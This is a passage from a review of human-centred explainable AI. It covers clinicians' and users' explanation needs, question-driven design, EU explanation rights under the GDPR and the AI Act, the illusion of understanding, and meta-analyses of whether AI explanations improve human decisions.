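The developers had expected to need methods such as LIME and SHAP. They wanted to know which patterns the model had found, and one data scientist admitted that they had assumed, without asking, that the clinicians did too. Miller and colleagues accused AI researchers of almost exactly this.

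Sporsem and colleagues see the graph as an example of *evaluative AI*, Miller's later proposal that a system should give evidence for and against the options a person is considering, without having to recommend one. The graph fits this only loosely, because it still comes with an overall risk score and shows when the risk was high but not why. Hanne found a clenched fist, but nobody knows whether the model had responded to it. Sporsem and colleagues warn that clinicians may wrongly conclude that the model reasons as they do and then trust it too much.

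The study was about trust, so it does not show whether the model or the clinicians were right about the eighth infant. Two of its authors were also informants, and the university and hospital involved may profit if the system reaches the market.

### Five psychologists and a mental-health model

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine psychologists who screen patients for an online clinic in Denmark. In a session of about an hour, each tried out a model that recommends treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia, using invented patients. The screen showed the probability of each treatment, how uncertain that probability was, and which of the patient's answers counted for and against the treatment.

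At the start of the session, the psychologists wanted help reading the charts. Then they looked for things the model might have missed, and all five objected that it ignored what patients had written in their own words. Finally, they wanted evidence that its predictions were accurate and a guarantee that it would take suicide risk into account. They were fairly comfortable letting it send clear cases on to an interview, but not letting it turn people away.

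Kelly and colleagues call this sequence a "trust journey" and believe it emerged from free use of the system. However, their interview guide covered first impressions, then uncertainty and explanations, and only then trust and past accuracy, so the order of the psychologists' demands may reflect the order of the questions. The Norwegian study is better evidence of change because it followed clinicians from one real case to the next, and their questions came from disagreements with the system, not from an interviewer.

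The explanations did help with one of the invented patients. His questionnaire scores were low throughout, and several psychologists were unsure what to recommend until the explanation drew their attention to an answer they had overlooked, in which he said he had a phobia. They were less satisfied when the model relied on a demographic feature and the screen didn't show why it should matter. One complained that this "doesn't tell the story why the item is important", which supports Miller's view that people want causes and not just statistics.

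### When people want an explanation at all

The Norwegian clinicians wanted no explanation for the first infant, and half of the Merlin users would make little effort to find one. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that XAI researchers too readily assume that people want explanations and will read them. They apply Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein's theory that people decide whether to seek information by considering whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will improve their understanding. People avoid information they expect to do harm and ignore information they expect to make no difference.

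This explains fairly well what happened in the clinic. An explanation might have changed what the clinicians did next only when the system's output conflicted with their own judgment. A refused loan applicant may want to know what to change but not want to read a list of her shortcomings.

Beretta and Rinzivillo add that people often misjudge how valuable information is to them. Someone might keep asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the prediction will help them prevent something they can't control. Someone else might skip the section on a financial plan's limitations because it makes them anxious. A designer who offered only the explanations users look for would therefore leave out some they need.

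The argument comes from a position paper with no new data, and the theory can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. It can explain why the applicant read her explanation (she wanted to act on it) or why she didn't (she wanted to avoid feeling bad). Beretta and Rinzivillo don't say how people weigh the three considerations against each other, which makes it hard to predict who will read which explanations.

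They also ask when to offer explanations of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. An explanation before the task may overload the user, one during it may distract them, and one afterwards comes too late to prevent harm.

### Questions with and without a foil

Many of the questions in these studies are contrastive. Hanne wanted to know why the risk was 8 per cent rather than 0 or 1. The birder who looked for the white eyebrow wanted the feature that separates a marsh wren from a house wren, which is the kind of answer Lipton's difference condition requires. The IBM designers' observation that people ask "why" after a surprise also fits, as Liao and colleagues note, because a surprised person had expected something else. Liao and colleagues may have been especially alert to contrasts, since they had read Miller's review and prepared a "why not" question in advance, but Hanne's question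 was unprompted.

Because the system usually doesn't know what the user expected, Liao and colleagues suggest letting users name the alternative themselves.

Other questions had no obvious foil. People wanted to know how confident the system was, what it was bad at, what data the developers had used, how it would change and how other people had got on with it. Most of these questions are about the system as a whole, which was not Miller's focus. A confidence score or a colleague's good experience doesn't explain an output in Lipton's sense, but users evidently want this information too. A designer who relied only on the theory of contrastive explanation might tell a birder why the app identified a bird as one kind of wren rather than another, without mentioning that it often confuses the two.

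### What people cannot tell an interviewer

All of these samples are small, so they can show that a need exists but not how common it is. A more basic problem is that people may not know what would help them. The Norwegian clinicians had nothing to ask for until a prediction conflicted with their own judgement. Sporsem and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of interviews, focus groups and surveys, which found that interviews were the most efficient way to learn what explanations people need, but it did not include observation.

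People can also be wrong about what has helped them. One of the Danish psychologists trusted the model more after using it because its output matched the psychologist's own judgment, but conceded that both might be wrong. Kareem and colleagues note that even data scientists can misread explanation tools.

The clinicians in Norway liked the five-second graph and used it, but it could still have made their judgements worse. To find out, someone would have to check the assessments they made with and without the graph against the diagnoses the children received a year or two later.

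## Design projects and laws that start from the recipient

Human-centred XAI means developing explanations from the needs of the people who will use them, and testing them with those people. As a working procedure, it has six steps:

1. Identify who needs an explanation and what they will do with it.
2. Collect their questions about the system.
3. Match each kind of question to a method that can answer it.
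4. Build a prototype.
5. Test it with the same people.
6. Revise it, and test again if necessary.

### Fifty-four questions about patients at risk

In 2020, a technology company was working with a large hospital on a model that predicts which patients are at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. Doctors and nurses would use it to decide which patients needed more attention. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, by Vera Liao and several IBM colleagues, describes how the team designed the model's explanations.

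The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses for 45 to 60 minutes each. It first asked how they already judged risk, then what they would want to know from an AI system that predicted it, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like. The interviewees came up with 54 questions, between 3 and 12 each. The team sorted these with the IBM question bank and prioritized the four largest categories.

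| Question | Participants who asked it | What the team decided to show |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this patient at risk? | 9 of 9 | The features that contributed most to the prediction |
| What could lower the risk? | 6 | The changes that would lower the prediction most |
| What data did the developers use? | 5 | A note on the source, size, demographics and gaps of the data |
| When is the model unreliable? | 4 | An uncertainty range for each prediction |

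Some of the answers fit the questions better than others. Participants wanted to know which patients the model did worse on. The engineers doubted that a general description of its limits would help much, so they showed the uncertainty of each prediction instead. That can warn a doctor about one patient, but it doesn't show whether the model does badly on, say, patients with a particular condition. For the "why" questions, the team's guide suggested methods such as LIME and SHAP, but the team chose another way of scoring features because they could reuse code from an earlier project.

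The first prototype listed the changes that would most reduce a patient's predicted risk, and by how much. The team compared this list with what participants had said they needed and found that doctors could not act on it. Some items, such as past emergency visits, could not be changed, and the others came with no advice on how to change them. The engineers therefore stopped the algorithm from suggesting impossible changes. With help from medical experts, the team linked common risk factors to resources, so that "pneumonia risk" led to information about a vaccine and "smoking" to programmes for quitting.

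This is much more useful to a doctor, but the algorithm finds changes that would lower the prediction, whereas the doctors had asked what would help the patient. The developers trained the model mainly on insurance claims, so deleting an old diagnosis from someone's record might lower the prediction without making that person any healthier.

The designers showed the prototype to the same nine participants and passed on their feedback, but the company kept the results and the final system confidential. The published account therefore shows how users' answers changed the design, but not whether the design helped them.

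### Explaining fake reviews in shoppers' terms

A more recent project did publish its test results. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues wanted to tell online shoppers why a system had classified a product review as genuine or fake. A common method highlights the words that most affected the classification. But genuine and fake reviews use much the same words, so the highlights often look arbitrary.

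The researchers interviewed ten people, who thought aloud while judging genuine and fake reviews. They tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and to distrust long or promotional reviews, contradictions and studio-quality photos. The researchers wrote these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT, which classified each review and gave at least two or three reasons based on the cues. They then used a second prompt to have ChatGPT turn those reasons into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation" in simple language.

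They then recruited 166 online shoppers, but do not say that any of them had been interviewed earlier. For each of six reviews, every shopper saw a written explanation and a highlighted version side by side and compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

| Quality | Average score |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
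| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with deciding | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

These differences are large, but they are not six independent results, because most of the scores were closely related. Satisfaction and ease of understanding, for example, had a correlation of about 0.99. It is safer to say that people strongly preferred the written explanations overall.

That preference doesn't show that the explanations would help anyone spot a fake. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so a convincing explanation could only push people towards the right answer. One explanation for why a review was fake was based partly on a supposed contradiction: the writer had bought the product for a daughter at Christmas and also for a son's birthday. But a parent can have both a daughter and a son. The review was fake, but a shopper who applied the same reasoning to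 other reviews would reject some honest ones.

The study also can't show that the interviews made a difference. The written explanations were compared with highlights from a different classifier, so the two versions differed in format, in the system they explained and in whether they used shoppers' cues. A third version, written by ChatGPT without those cues, would have shown whether the cues added anything. The interviewees were also an unusual sample of shoppers, since seven of the ten studied or worked in computing or human-computer interaction.

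Projects like these can show that a procedure is workable. The hospital team needed at most nine hours of interviews to learn things that changed its design. But these projects can't show that the procedure works better than designing without user interviews, because nobody built the same system that way. A fair test would have two teams explain the same model, one with interviews and one without, and compare how well people decided with each version. Comparing published projects is a poor substitute because they measure different things. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 user studies and sorted what researchers had measured into six categories.

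### Three places to start

Researchers who want explanations to start from people disagree about what to look at first. Miller would begin with what philosophers and psychologists already know about explanation. Liao's procedure begins with questions from the people who will use the particular system. A third approach, *social transparency*, begins with the organisation around the system.

In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024), social transparency means adding to an AI's output a record of who did what with it, when and why. For example, a sales tool that suggests a price could show this record with the suggestion. The reasoning is that people and AI systems make decisions together, so an account of the algorithm alone leaves out part of what happened. Developers can add the record without changing the model, even if nobody can see inside it.

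Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan to a self-employed applicant. The three approaches might lead to these messages for the loan officer (all the details are invented):

| Approach | Message |
|---|---|
| Miller | "The model would have recommended approval if her income had not fallen last year." |
| Liao | "Only 2 per cent of the borrowers in the training data were self-employed." |
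| Ehsan and Riedl | "In March, a colleague overruled the model for two similar applicants because it mistakes start-up costs for falling income. Both are repaying on time." |

All three messages could be true, but the first gives the officer a reason to refuse, the second a reason to doubt the model, and the third a reason to approve. The bank could show all three, but that might overload the officer.

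The second message would appear only if officers had asked about the data, and officers at another bank might have asked about something else. Miller's approach needs no access to users at the start, but it relies on findings about how people explain things to each other. Social transparency passes on experience that neither a psychologist nor a new officer would have, but also colleagues' mistakes, just as easily. Two good loans are also very weak evidence that the model is wrong.

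The choice is different for the applicant, because the first message tells her what counted against her, which she can dispute or try to change. The bank probably couldn't share notes about other customers with her, but it could tell her whether a person had reviewed her case.

The approaches can be combined, and some researchers have worked on more than one. Liao, for example, worked with Ehsan, Riedl and others to propose social transparency in 2021. Other people's experience with a system had already come up in the IBM interviews.

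### Objections to asking users

One objection is that needs differ too much for a handful of interviews to capture. In the hospital project, a participant with long experience of AI asked 12 of the 54 questions. The team ranked categories by the number of questions, so she had four times as much influence as someone who asked three. Counting how many people asked about each category would correct this. A team can handle larger differences, such as those between loan officers and applicants, by repeating the procedure for each group.

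Users may also ask for something that misleads them. The hospital participants wanted the system to increase their confidence in using it, which could lead to over-reliance. A designer could, for example, try to raise their confidence only when the model is right, and then test whether that happens. Naveed and colleagues recommend judging an explanation both by whether people can use it to check how the system decided and by whether it points to evidence they can assess, but their own experiment measured only people's impressions.

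Interviews are only a small part of the cost of tailoring explanations. The hospital project also needed designers, data scientists, XAI researchers and medical experts. For teams that cannot reach enough users, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* suggests picking the questions that seem to apply from the 50 in the question bank. This is more systematic than starting from nothing, but developers are again guessing what users want. Language models may make it cheaper to reword an explanation for different readers, but someone still has to find out what those readers need.

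Finally, participation can be token. The hospital team had already chosen a neural network for its accuracy, which ruled out a simpler model that doctors could have read directly. Four of the nine participants came from the company, and no patients took part, although they were the people affected. Liao and her co-authors point out that users' needs can influence the choice of model if the team consults them early enough. But the procedure doesn't require a company to act on what it hears or to consult everyone with a stake. A bank, for example, has far more commercial reason to ask its loan officers what they need than to ask the people it refuses.

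### What a refused customer can demand

The law can give those people a claim to an explanation whether or not a designer has thought of them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), CK's credit score was good, so the obvious contrastive question for her was why she had failed the check rather than passed it.

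The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given this information to a person identified as CK. The court that had to enforce that decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company should do in practice.

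The CJEU ruled on case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how. The explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because it is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A formula also doesn't show a customer what values the company entered for her, and she may need to challenge a mistake in those values. The Court suggested that a company could say how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not require this, and the press release gives no rule for choosing which counterfactual to mention.

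A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or another person's protected data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

The requirement to describe what the company actually did limits how far it can tailor an explanation to the recipient. Naveed and colleagues designed their explanations to match how shoppers think, rather than to reproduce how the classifier worked. A credit agency that did the same would probably fall short of the ruling, even if its customers liked the explanations. However, the press release does not require companies to test whether customers understand their explanations, and such testing is the main demand of human-centred XAI.

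Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, adds a second right. People can request "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a loan applicant would ask the bank, not the model's developer. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

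Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, so Article 86 may matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with a model's help. To explain the model's role, the bank would have to say what the officer did with the model's recommendation. A list of feature scores would not include this, but the kind of record that Ehsan and Riedl propose could.

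Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the AI Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, provisions that the new law does not address keep their original dates, and these include Article 86. The amendments postponed other rules for high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as reasons.

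The postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. For credit scoring, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their new starting date as 2 December 2027. A refused applicant can invoke Article 86 today, but the bank could reply that its model does not yet legally count as high-risk. The amended text does not clearly settle the matter.

Even after that date, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly, with an exception for systems intended for public authorities (amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A private bank that keeps its old model might never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86. For now, an applicant refused by an automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

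## Studies comparing felt understanding with tested understanding

Psychologists have found that people often can't tell when they have understood something. This limits what a company can learn by showing users several explanations and keeping the one they like best, though it could do so cheaply. The shoppers who compared explanations of fake reviews, for example, strongly preferred written ones to highlighted words, but that preference alone doesn't show that they understood the written ones better.

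### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on how well people think they understand everyday things. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step account of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

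People's ratings of their own understanding fell after they tried to explain the items. The drop was about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49), according to one estimate based on two of the experiments. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

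People may mistake knowing how to use a device for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a loan officer may know what to do with a credit score without knowing how the model produced it.

However, the drop in ratings is a poor measure of how badly someone misunderstands a particular device. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing, such as a zipper, also said they knew less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Explaining may therefore lower people's confidence in general, so finding out what they know requires checking their answers.

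### Empty reasons and irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) examined whether people notice the content of a reason. An experimenter approached 120 adults at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and some also heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

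| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when people asked for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason when they asked for a big one. If this carries over to AI, people might accept an empty explanation of a recommended recipe but not of a refused loan.

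The result may not be reliable. Each group in the original study had only 15 to 25 people, and *Mindlessness or mindfulness* describes two later copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, that failed to replicate it. In a third, people agreed less often when the experimenter said they didn't want to wait than when they claimed to feel sick, so people were evidently listening to the reason. Letting someone use a copier also doesn't require understanding anything.

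Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested explanations more directly. One item was the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions of each also included the claim that brain scans had linked the effect to frontal lobe circuits, which explains nothing further.

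Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) summarise the results in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. But the irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. It didn't do so for 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when the irrelevant neuroscience was included.

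The effect seems real but fairly small. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect on lay people. In their own online study of 430 people, the neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. But when they tried one item on 887 biology and biochemistry students over the years, the neuroscience hardly helped the bad explanation and made the good one less satisfying.

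People also have preferences that have little to do with accuracy. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* reports that they like longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that add an empty label. The preference for more causes seems to conflict with Lombrozo's finding that people favour simple explanations, and probably depends on the task. If a bank let applicants choose, they might prefer "our neural network detected an adverse risk profile" to "your income was too low", although the first tells them less.

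### The same errors with AI

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) used a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations to 30 people in three groups. One group received no explanation, one received a real explanation, and one received a "placebic" explanation, which conveyed no information. A bank, for example, might give the placebic explanation "We refused your application because our system calculated this result." Eiband and colleagues concluded that placebic explanations may produce about as much trust as real ones. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a difference, and it measured trust rather than understanding.

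People can also underrate a system because of its explanations. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, an image classification experiment by Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had seen. Convincing explanations don't always persuade people either. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants tended to stick with their own intuition, and those who received plausible but inaccurate explanations were less likely to follow the AI.

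The closest counterpart to Rozenblit and Keil's work is *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), by Michael Chromik and colleagues. They gave people without technical training SHAP scores for individual predictions and let them work out how the model behaved overall. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 crowd workers took part online. Participants rated their understanding lower after the researchers had tested it. A rejected loan applicant who sees the scores for her own case could likewise believe, wrongly, that she now knows the bank's lending policy.

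In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) interprets these and other experiments as evidence that most participants do not engage with explanations, and that those who engage become overconfident.

### Data scientists who misread their tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools and surveyed another 197. One tool was SHAP, and the other displayed a type of model meant to be readable on its own.

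Few of the participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, yet many trusted them. The researchers had also planted common flaws in the data, of the kind data scientists are supposed to use these tools to catch. For example, they replaced missing ages with the average, which produced a suspicious spike in the chart at that age. Some participants noticed oddities like this but found reasons why they might make sense.

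*The Who in XAI* (2024), by Upol Ehsan and colleagues, compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations, according to Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*

These results seem to conflict with Weisberg's, whose experts were not fooled, but her experts were judging claims about their own subject. A data scientist can know a lot about machine learning without knowing exactly what a SHAP chart means. Expertise may even add to the illusion of understanding. Gaviria and Corredor describe research by Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics.

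### Charts explained by a language model

A language model can now turn such a chart into plain English. In August 2026, Truss and colleagues recruited 128 people to test whether this helps. The charts came from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart once on its own and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol, and rated two statements from 1 to 5 each time.

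| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart with text |
|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model works" | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust in the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 |

The study therefore measured *perceived* understanding and did not test whether participants had understood the charts or the models. Nearly all of the gain in trust was statistically associated with the gain in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have improved people's understanding or only created an illusion of it. An illusion is quite possible, since another experiment in 2026 found that explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

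Some details of the study give further reason for caution. The text had six parts, but people spent only about 5 per cent longer on pages that included it, a difference that could be due to chance. The text may have saved them time working out the chart, or they may have barely read it. In the circuit board scenario, the text also mentioned that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent. This is a good reason to trust the system but doesn't explain how it works, yet perceived understanding rose more in this scenario than in any other.

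A third version, with fluent text that contained no information, would have helped to separate real understanding from the illusion of it. If that text had raised ratings just as much, the gain would have had little to do with understanding.

### How to test understanding

Testing understanding requires questions that have right answers. The most common method is to show people a new case and ask them to predict the model's output. If the explanations taught them how the model works, they should do better than people who saw none. This comparison matters because people can score well without understanding the model. If a bank's model refuses 80 per cent of applications, someone who always answers "refused" will be right 80 per cent of the time. People can also do well by assuming that the model is sensible, until it does something strange. If the new case comes with its own explanation, they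 may infer the answer from it, because a list of an applicant's shortcomings suggests a refusal.

Asking people to spot the model's errors is closer to a loan officer's job. But an experienced officer may recognise a bad decision from knowledge of lending, without understanding the model. Someone who rejects every output will also catch every error, so the test has to include correct outputs and penalise people for rejecting them. Error-spotting can also mean finding a flaw in the model as a whole, as when the students in the LIME experiment realised that a classifier was using snow to identify wolves.

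Researchers can also ask what would change the result, which suits a refused applicant best. If the bank has told her that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, asking her for that figure tests only her memory. Asking whether £40,000 and no debts would have been enough better tests whether she understands how income and debt combine. It also meets Walton's requirement that listeners should not be able to answer by repeating what they heard. But a single counterfactual doesn't show how income and debt combine, so she might answer wrongly because the explanation was incomplete. A right answer may also hold only for cases close to her own.

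Even people who pass such a test may not make better decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, examined this by showing participants pictures of meals and giving them an AI system to help judge whether the fat content was above a certain level. The system explained its answers with either examples of similar meals or the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, participants only had to predict the system's answer (a *proxy task*). In another, they made the decision themselves.

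Neither the results of the proxy task nor participants' ratings of trust and preference predicted how the explanations would perform in the real task, even when the ratings came from the same people who had made the decisions. Predicting a system's answer requires close attention to the system, whereas someone making a decision can ignore the explanation and follow the recommendation. The study used one fairly simple task, so it doesn't show that proxy tasks always mislead, only that researchers can't assume they work. Many of the human-grounded evaluations that Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended use proxy tasks.

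### Neither intuition nor preference

Kaur's study supports the criticism that researchers' intuition is a poor guide. If data scientists can trust charts they misread, then colleagues telling a researcher that a new chart is clear is very weak evidence that they understand it. But letting users choose the explanation they like wouldn't solve this problem, because their impressions would be untested too.

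A designer who wanted to follow users' ratings would also have to decide which ratings to follow. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. People did not consistently prefer contrastive explanations to full ones, but they trusted the programs more when given contrastive explanations. Full explanations produced less trust than no explanation. Users may also dislike measures that help them. Miller reports an experiment in which measures such as making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation slightly reduced over-reliance but were the ones participants liked least.

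It is still worth asking users what they want to know. An applicant who asks why the bank approved her neighbour can hardly be wrong about having that question, though she may be wrong to think the bank's reply has answered it. The illusion of understanding is therefore less likely to affect the hospital project, which collected doctors' questions, than the experiment in which shoppers rated explanations.

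Testing doesn't remove the researcher's judgement either, because the researcher has to choose the test. Testing loan applicants on how well they predict the model's output assumes that this is what they need to understand. It would make more sense to test whether an applicant can find a mistake in her data or name a change that would get her the loan, and whether a loan officer overrules the model when it is wrong. If two explanations do equally well on the relevant test, the designer can reasonably use the one people prefer, since they are more likely to read it.

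## Controlled experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

Many researchers have tested whether people make better decisions when an AI system explains its answers. The standard experiment has three groups. One decides alone, one sees the AI's answer, and one sees the answer with an explanation.

### Why the middle group matters

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments, with 705 people in total. In one, people decided which of two sparrow species was in a photo. In the other, they judged whether emails were fraudulent. The AI was a *concept bottleneck model*, which first detects features that people can recognise, such as a striped chest or a sense of time pressure, and then works out its answer from those features alone. It was right about 8 of the 10 items each person saw. A fourth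 group could also correct the features and see whether the answer changed.

| What people saw | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | 76% |
| Answer | 79% | 81% |
| Answer and features | 82% | 83% |
| Answer and editable features | 83% | 83% |

With sparrows, people shown both the answer and the features were 9 points more accurate than unaided people, but 6 of those points came from the answer alone, and the other 3 could easily be due to chance. Only the comparison between the second and third rows measures what the explanation adds, because a comparison with unaided people measures the answer and the explanation together.

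The sparrow results also do not establish that showing people the features helped more than showing them only the answer. People who saw the features did significantly better than unaided people, while people who saw only the answer did not, but the two groups with AI did not differ significantly from each other.

About a third of the people who could edit the features never did. When Bogani and colleagues left them out of the sparrow results, the rest scored 86 per cent, which was just statistically significantly better than people who saw only the answer. But people who edit may be more careful, and the researchers did not remove less careful people from the other groups. Leaving out the non-editors made no difference in the email task. Explanations helped most clearly there with the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the features judged 68 per cent of these correctly, against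 55 per cent for people who saw only the answer.

Two papers from 2021 made many researchers doubt that explanations help people make better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

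### Pooled results

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different scales, it usually expresses each difference between groups in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 means that the average person with support does better than about 69 per cent of people without it. With an effect of 0.1, the figure is about 54 per cent.

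Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (an effect size of 0.23). In one set of experiments, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so they would have done better to copy it every time. With pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. The same pattern appeared across the whole collection: the combination beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and did worse when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task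 are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

Explanations made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues advised researchers to pay less attention to them. However, they compared all the results with explanations against all those without, and the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, which could have hidden a real effect.

Haag (2026) answers the question more directly in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Haag made the two comparisons separately, using 27 articles about classification tasks.

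| Comparison | Participants | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no support | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from the AI's answers. Even 0.09 may be too high, because weaker studies reported larger effects. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers did not explain how they had assigned people to groups, or if they excluded some participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns, and 0.05 (not significantly different from zero) in low-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

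The type of explanation made no significant difference either. The effect over AI alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The last two estimates are imprecise, so a modest benefit or a modest harm remains possible. Haag interprets the results to mean that no format is best in general, because each suits only some tasks. The weak result for counterfactuals fits the IBM interviews, in which questions about what would change an answer were rare. Participants in these experiments, like most users of the IBM products, make the decisions and are not the people affected by them.

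### A more favourable result for explanations

A newer meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), seems to contradict Haag's. Its AI agents search for new experiments, extract their results and update the estimates on a schedule. By 26 October 2026, they had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers, all about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, people's gains over working alone were larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

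Both findings can be true, because Haag compared explained AI with unexplained AI, while *AutoAnalysis* compared how much each improved on no AI. Suppose unaided people score 60 per cent in two experiments. In the first, a weak AI gives answers without explanations, and people reach 65 per cent. In the second, a strong AI gives answers with explanations, and people reach 80 per cent. The gain is four times as large with the explained AI, which would count in favour of explanations under the method in *AutoAnalysis*. But if people in the second experiment would also have reached 80 per cent with the answers alone, the explanations added nothing, and Haag's comparison would give an effect of zero.

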